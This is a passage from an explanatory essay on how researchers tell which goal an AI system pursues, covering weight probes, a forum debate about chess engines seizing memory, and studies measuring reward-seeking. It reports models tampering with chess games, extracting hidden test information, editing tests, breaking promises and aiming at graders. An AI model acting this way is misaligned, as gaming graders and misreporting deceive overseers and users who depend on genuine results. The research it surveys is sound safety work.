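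To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks required the network to separate two clouds of points, but the clouds differed between tasks. They then used linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, neither kind of classifier did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

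The experiment has little bearing on the probes used in chess, Sokoban and the grid world. Those probes read a network's activity, the numbers it computes for a particular input, and researchers trained and tested each probe on the same network. That network encodes the goal's position the same way from one grid to the next, so the probe is unaffected even if another network encodes it differently.

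Raw weights are also unusually hard to read. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs. Ten hidden units can appear in 3,628,800 different orders that all compute the same function, and a classifier that sees 1,000 networks has little chance of learning that these are equivalent. Multiplying a linear network's layers together gives a single matrix that doesn't depend on the order of the units. A classifier given this matrix, or the networks' outputs on a fixed set of points, could presumably tell the tasks apart, so chance performance on raw weights doesn't show that the information is missing. Separating clouds of points is a goal only in a weak sense, because the network takes no actions that could bring anything about.

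The argument is stronger against a detector that would work on any model, which is what Xu and Rivera hope to build. Their classifier worked across copies of one Llama model that all started from the same weights, but they have not shown that it works on other kinds of model. Maar and colleagues likewise had to calculate a new direction for every model they steered. Still, training may produce far fewer mechanisms than are possible. Taufeeque's team found the same main parts in four more Sokoban networks that it had trained separately.

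Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse that always finds cheese may internally be searching for something yellow. If cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, no probe will find "cheese" in the mouse's head, although an observer would naturally say the mouse wants cheese. This is a good reason not to rely on probes alone. It also suggests a simple behavioral test: put a yellow toy in the maze and see whether the mouse goes to it.

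### Without a board or a best move

Blocksworld and the grid worlds are convenient to use for testing for the same reasons games are. A program can work out the tallest tower or the shortest route, and the list of possible actions is short. Most of what language models do has neither feature. For example, no program can calculate the best reply to a request for advice, so a tester needs another judge, whose own preferences affect the score.

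Random behavior is also a poor baseline for text because a random string of words isn't a reply, whereas a random legal move in chess is still a move. A measure such as MEG, which compares predictions based on a goal with random choice, might therefore give a high score to almost any fluent answer if fluency helps at all with the goal. Comparing a model's behavior with and without the goal in its prompt might work better.

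Probing and patching carry over to language models in principle, but the researcher has to know where to look. Leela's network has a token for every square, so Jenner's team knew where a future rook move might leave traces. Text has no token for a word the model hasn't yet written. Rhymes are convenient because they fix the place and sound of a word in advance, but Maar and colleagues still had to try every layer and several positions and keep whichever worked best. For a plan such as winning an argument over several pages, nobody has a list of the possible plans to train a probe on.

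Written reasoning seems to fill this gap, because the model states its plan in words. An engine's search tree plays a similar role, but the engine picks its move from the tree, whereas a language model can also work things out without writing them down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people follow what these systems are doing are weakening. One of the changes is that models now solve harder problems with no visible working. Gemini 1.5 Pro revealed its carelessness by writing that it ought to measure again. A newer model might reach the same decision without writing about it, and a tester would have to infer it from the number of measurements or look for it in the model's internal activity.

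Changing the goal is much easier with a language model than with Leela's network, whose input leaves out the rule for who wins. A tester can ask a language model for the shortest tower instead of the tallest and see whether it switches, without changing its weights. A model that switches has shown that it can pursue whichever goal the prompt states, much as Stockfish would pursue a new one if a programmer changed its score for checkmate. The block and grid tasks were not built to test whether the model would also pursue a goal that the prompt doesn't state.

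## Telling which goal a language model pursues

A language model that follows its prompt may still have aims that no prompt mentions, and these may concern things outside the task, such as the program that scores its answers. Before there were real cases in language models, people in AI safety argued about whether a simpler system, a chess engine, has a goal of winning that concerns only the game on the board.

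### Could an engine learn to shut down other programs?

In a forum discussion of Shah's objection that every behavior maximizes some utility function, one commenter recalled that Steve Omohundro, who had argued that an AI with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources, used a chess-playing AI as his example. If any program is fully goal-directed, a chess engine seems to be. Yet engines had become superhuman at chess and Go, and none had tried to stop the other programs on its computer to get more computing power. The commenter thought a theory of goals that couldn't explain this was not very useful.

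Another commenter argued that a tree search over chess moves would never find the option of stopping another program, because it examines only legal moves and stopping a program isn't one. An evolutionary algorithm, which varies programs and keeps the successful ones, might learn to do it. When someone suggested that engines simply hadn't run for long enough, another person asked what mechanism would ever lead Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, to stop another program.

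A third commenter then described how AlphaZero might come to stop other programs without having any action that does so:

1. A search tree takes up memory, and it grows very fast if the search tries many moves in each position.
2. If the programmer forgot to limit the tree, or set the limit wrongly, the computer runs out of memory. The operating system then stops a program to free some, and that program may not be the engine.
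3. With more memory, the engine searches more positions, evaluates them more accurately and wins more often.
4. Training reinforces what led to the wins, including a tendency to search widely early in the game until the memory runs out.

The engine would not need to represent the other programs. Something similar had happened in a tic-tac-toe contest on an unlimited board, where an evolved program won by making the board so large that its opponents crashed. The commenter conceded that AlphaZero itself might never detect the benefit, which could look like noise in its evaluations. The scenario is more plausible for a variant in which the network directly controls how the search tree grows.

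The two sides disagree about what counts as an action. One counts only the moves that the engine outputs, while the other also counts what the program does to its computer while choosing them. The first is right about a search with fixed code, which cannot learn from its side effects, but the second is right about a network trained with rewards for winning, because training can reinforce anything under the network's control that produces wins. The first commenter replied that the whole story depends on details of memory management, which a programmer could fix with a memory cap and which nobody would have noticed by studying theorems about utility maximizers.

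An engine that had learned to fill a computer's memory would still be a poor example of a system with a goal that extends beyond the board. With its weights frozen, it would keep doing this even where it gained nothing, much as a rat with a habit keeps pressing a lever. As another participant put it, the engine's programmers had given it an imaginary universe containing only chess. Programmers cannot take that shortcut with a goal like maximizing the number of diamonds in the physical world. A language model is not confined to chess either, because the text it learned from also describes computers, files and graders.

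### Beating Stockfish without outplaying it

Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, ran the corresponding experiment in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025). They told language models to win a game against a strong chess engine and let them issue commands on the computer running the game. The models were much too weak to win by playing. Some of those trained to reason at length tampered with the game instead, without any suggestion that they should. OpenAI's o1-preview tried this in more than a third of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in about a tenth, though only a minority of the attempts succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally tried it only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would not work.

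In this experiment, the model can take either of the actions that separate the two sides of the forum debate. A tester who recorded only the chess moves would miss the tampering, because any score depends on which variables the tester includes.

Newer models cheat too. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests, and that METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Models differed in METR's comparison, as they had in the chess experiment, so cheating doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of giving a language model a goal and a computer.

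### Three goals behind one success

It is tempting to conclude that a model that tampers wants a high score and a model that doesn't wants what its user wants. Neither follows. Suppose a model plays chess for a user while an automatic grader counts its recorded wins:

| Situation | Goal: win by legal moves | Goal: do what the user wants | Goal: get a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent is weak and the user wants a win | Play well | Play well | Play well |
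| The opponent is too strong, but the model could alter the recorded result | Play on and lose | Play on, or admit that it can't win | Alter the result |
| The user hopes that the opponent, a child, will win | Play well | Play badly | Play well |

The first row is the usual situation in training and testing, and success there fits all three goals. The other rows separate the goals, but only if the model's beliefs match the assumptions in the table. A model that took "win" to mean "win by any means" could tamper to please the user. A model whose goal was a high score would play honestly if it suspected the grader was checking for tampering. To tell the goals apart, a tester has to control what the model believes about the grader and the user.

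Asking a model which goal it pursues, or reading its reasoning, doesn't settle the question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a version of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number, next to a stray block of data in which a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Here the written reasoning matches the action, but often it doesn't. In tests for this behavior, two versions of o3 discussed graders in 30 to 32 percent of runs and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

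### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured it by changing those beliefs and observing the model's behavior.

The researchers trained the beliefs into the model by continuing its training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides, all written as if the belief were true. They did not put the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models tend to recognize this as a test. One model decided to follow the users' preference because it reasoned that the graders would reward this, so it looked loyal to the users even though its reasoning showed that it was aiming for the graders' reward.

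Most of the beliefs concerned coding style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The documents attributed preferences to four parties: the grader that scores the model in training, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law that served as a control. About 4,600 documents covered each preference of each party. None showed an AI acting on a preference, because the model might then have imitated that AI.

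Changing the belief about the grader alone turned out not to be enough. In early trials, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. A model loyal to its users could likewise infer their wishes from the grader's. Højmark and colleagues therefore set two parties against each other and trained two copies of the model, with the preferences swapped in the second. If R is how often a copy writes in style A rather than style B, then

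gap = R(grader wants A, users want B) − R(grader wants B, users want A).

The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows the users, and 0 for one that ignores both. Any tendency the model already had toward style A affects both terms and largely cancels out.

To compare results across tasks, the researchers converted each rate to its log odds, because a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 1 to 5 percent counts as 1.65, while a rise from 50 to 54 percent counts as 0.16.

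The contrastive test uses the same logic as reversing the rule of tic-tac-toe, but with two conflicting announcements, because a single announcement of a new rule can't show whose rules the player cares about. It is like a chess tournament where the director announces that checkmate now loses and the sponsor announces that it still wins. The player's moves then show which of them the player is trying to satisfy. Unlike the chess player, the language model receives the announcements through extra training, which changes its weights.

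To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. On short Python tasks, every model favored the party it was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. That model had learned its role least well, and the unmodified gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, so the result may be due to failed training rather than a flaw in the test.

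### The grader's growing pull on o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to four snapshots of o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained only for capability, with no safety training. For each snapshot, they trained 36 copies, covering every pair of parties, three choices of style and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The gaps in the grader's favor grew from the early snapshots to the late ones, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

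This looks like a growing preference for the grader, but later snapshots could also be better at absorbing documents. In that case, a model that had always preferred the grader and had no preference among the others would show the same pattern. The researchers examined this explanation and several others, and found that none accounted for the change. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involves a promise. It was smaller on two other sets that they analyzed closely, and the evidence there was mixed.

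The promise task also served to test honesty. To finish a coding job, the model needs a tool that it has to promise its supervisor not to use. New documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the job at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each snapshot broke its promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Gap in log odds |
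|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The documents in which the grader rewards finishing hardly changed the late snapshot's behavior, since it had broken its promise nearly as often before seeing any documents. The large effect came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. Perhaps the model had already learned from its training that finishing the job is rewarded. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more likely to consider honesty, regardless of who was supposed to want it. On another task, where the model can falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, the difference between the effects of the two sets was again small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

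Further evidence came from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks in a way that taught them to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. These increases suggest that the models had learned something broader about pleasing graders, because a model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to change how it writes loops when it reads about a grader's preferences.

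Researchers have also found signs of this inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 represents training environments that are easier to exploit differently from those that are harder to exploit. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This intervention resembles the edits to the Sokoban player's plans, except that it changed something closer to an aim than to a route.

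### One failed replication

The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents may also have changed the copies in ways unrelated to the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not broadly compare the copies with the originals on unrelated tasks. An accidental difference between the documents about the grader and those about the users could shift every gap in the same direction, but wouldn't explain why the gap grew.

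*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the test did not show the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo may have learned less about graders, perhaps because its training was different or on a smaller scale. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warned that when the test finds nothing in a new model, nobody can tell whether the model doesn't seek reward or the documents failed to change its beliefs. Still, the result counts against assuming that reinforcement learning always produces the effect they saw in o3.

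A positive result is also ambiguous, because a model may follow the grader either because it values approval or because approval protects something else it wants, such as not having its weights changed. Both kinds of model would side with the grader as long as the grader has power over them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several aims that would lead a model to do well in training, and that similar aims are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. In principle, a tester could distinguish these models by breaking the link between approval and what it protects, as Kenton and colleagues do to separate goals from means. For example, new documents could describe a grader whose scores no longer affect training. A model that wanted approval for its own sake would keep following this grader, while a model that wanted only to protect its weights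 would have no reason to.

### What training selects

Since a model's behavior in training fits many goals, some researchers try to predict which one it will end up with. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from cognitive patterns, defined as computations within the AI that influence its actions. Betley (2026) quotes this definition in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, along with the example of a robot that grabs trash whenever its trash detector is active. Patterns can be as simple as this one or as general as "find out what the grader wants and do it".

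According to Mallen and Shlegeris, which patterns end up in control depends on how much the behavior they lead to causes training to select them, and on how likely they were to begin with. A pattern may start out likelier because it is simpler, for example, or closer to what the model learned from text. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts a prior probability.

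Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from another model. Suppose that a pattern of solving the problem honestly starts out 99 times as influential as a pattern of pleasing the grader. In most episodes both produce the same code, so training doesn't favor either. But in one episode out of 100, a test is faulty and only the grader-pleasing pattern passes it. If each such episode multiplies that pattern's relative influence by 1.1, the two patterns become about equally influential after 48 faulty-test episodes (1.1⁴⁸ ≈ 97), or about 4,800 episodes in total. If no test is ever faulty, the ratio stays at 99 to 1 however long training lasts, and the outcome depends entirely on the prior.

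The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. The account assumes that a model's computation can be divided into patterns that compete for influence, and it requires priors that nobody can determine from the model's behavior. Motivations here, like Dennett's desires, describe what a system does in order to predict what it will do next. The account does not imply that anything inside the model is structured like a motivation.

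The variety of training may matter as much as faulty tests. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking, a general strategy of working out what earns reward, with skills that each work in only one environment. If 12,000 training episodes all take place in one environment, the skill specific to it gets as much practice as reward-seeking. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each specific skill gets only 120 episodes, while reward-seeking can gain from all 12,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore win even if it starts out very improbable, as long as training is varied enough. If its starting probability is ten times lower, training must be roughly ten times more varied.

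*Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking competes only with local patterns, but useful patterns can be general without being reward-seeking. A commenter on the post gave arithmetic as an example. Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, and variety in training is enough to give it the same advantage over local skills. Reward-seeking can prevail over this strategy only if training includes cases where the grader and the user disagree, or if reward-seeking has the higher prior.

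In December 2026, Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). This framework describes quantitatively which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers checked it both on paper and on actual training runs. It relies on measuring how often a trait occurs, so applying it to reward-seeking requires a reliable way to recognize reward-seeking. The researchers hope such measurements will provide a way to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

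The rise in o3 is consistent with the toy model but doesn't test what the toy model implies about variety, because the later snapshots had more training as well as more varied training. A direct test would train several copies of one model for equally long on different numbers of environments, then measure the grader gap in each. AlphaZero would be at one extreme of such an experiment because it trains on a single game. The game's rules decide the result, so good play and high reward always coincide, and representing a grader would give AlphaZero no advantage beyond playing good moves.
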